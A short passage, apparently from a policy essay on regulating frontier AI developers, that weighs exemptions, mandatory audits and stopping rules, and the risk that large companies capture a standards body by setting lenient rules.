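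Exempting developers that are far from the frontier answers much of this objection. A company that has just crossed the threshold is a harder case, because it faces its first full audit while trying to catch up. Regulators could charge fees in proportion to revenue and phase in the most demanding requirements.

Ferguson objects most to the combination of regulation and an exemption, and companies do not need both. If a law required audits and specified when developers must stop, they would not have to agree on either among themselves. A company that sincerely wanted scrutiny should be content with such a law, even if it had no part in writing it.

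Large companies could also capture a standards body by keeping its rules weak. The American chemical industry's code set no targets, so it hardly threatened small competitors, but it did not make members cut pollution faster either. The six signatories of the Accord are now setting their own internal standards, and they have at least as much reason to make these lenient as to make them hard for others to meet. Public standards and a board on which the companies are a minority would guard against both lenient rules and rules that shut out competitors.
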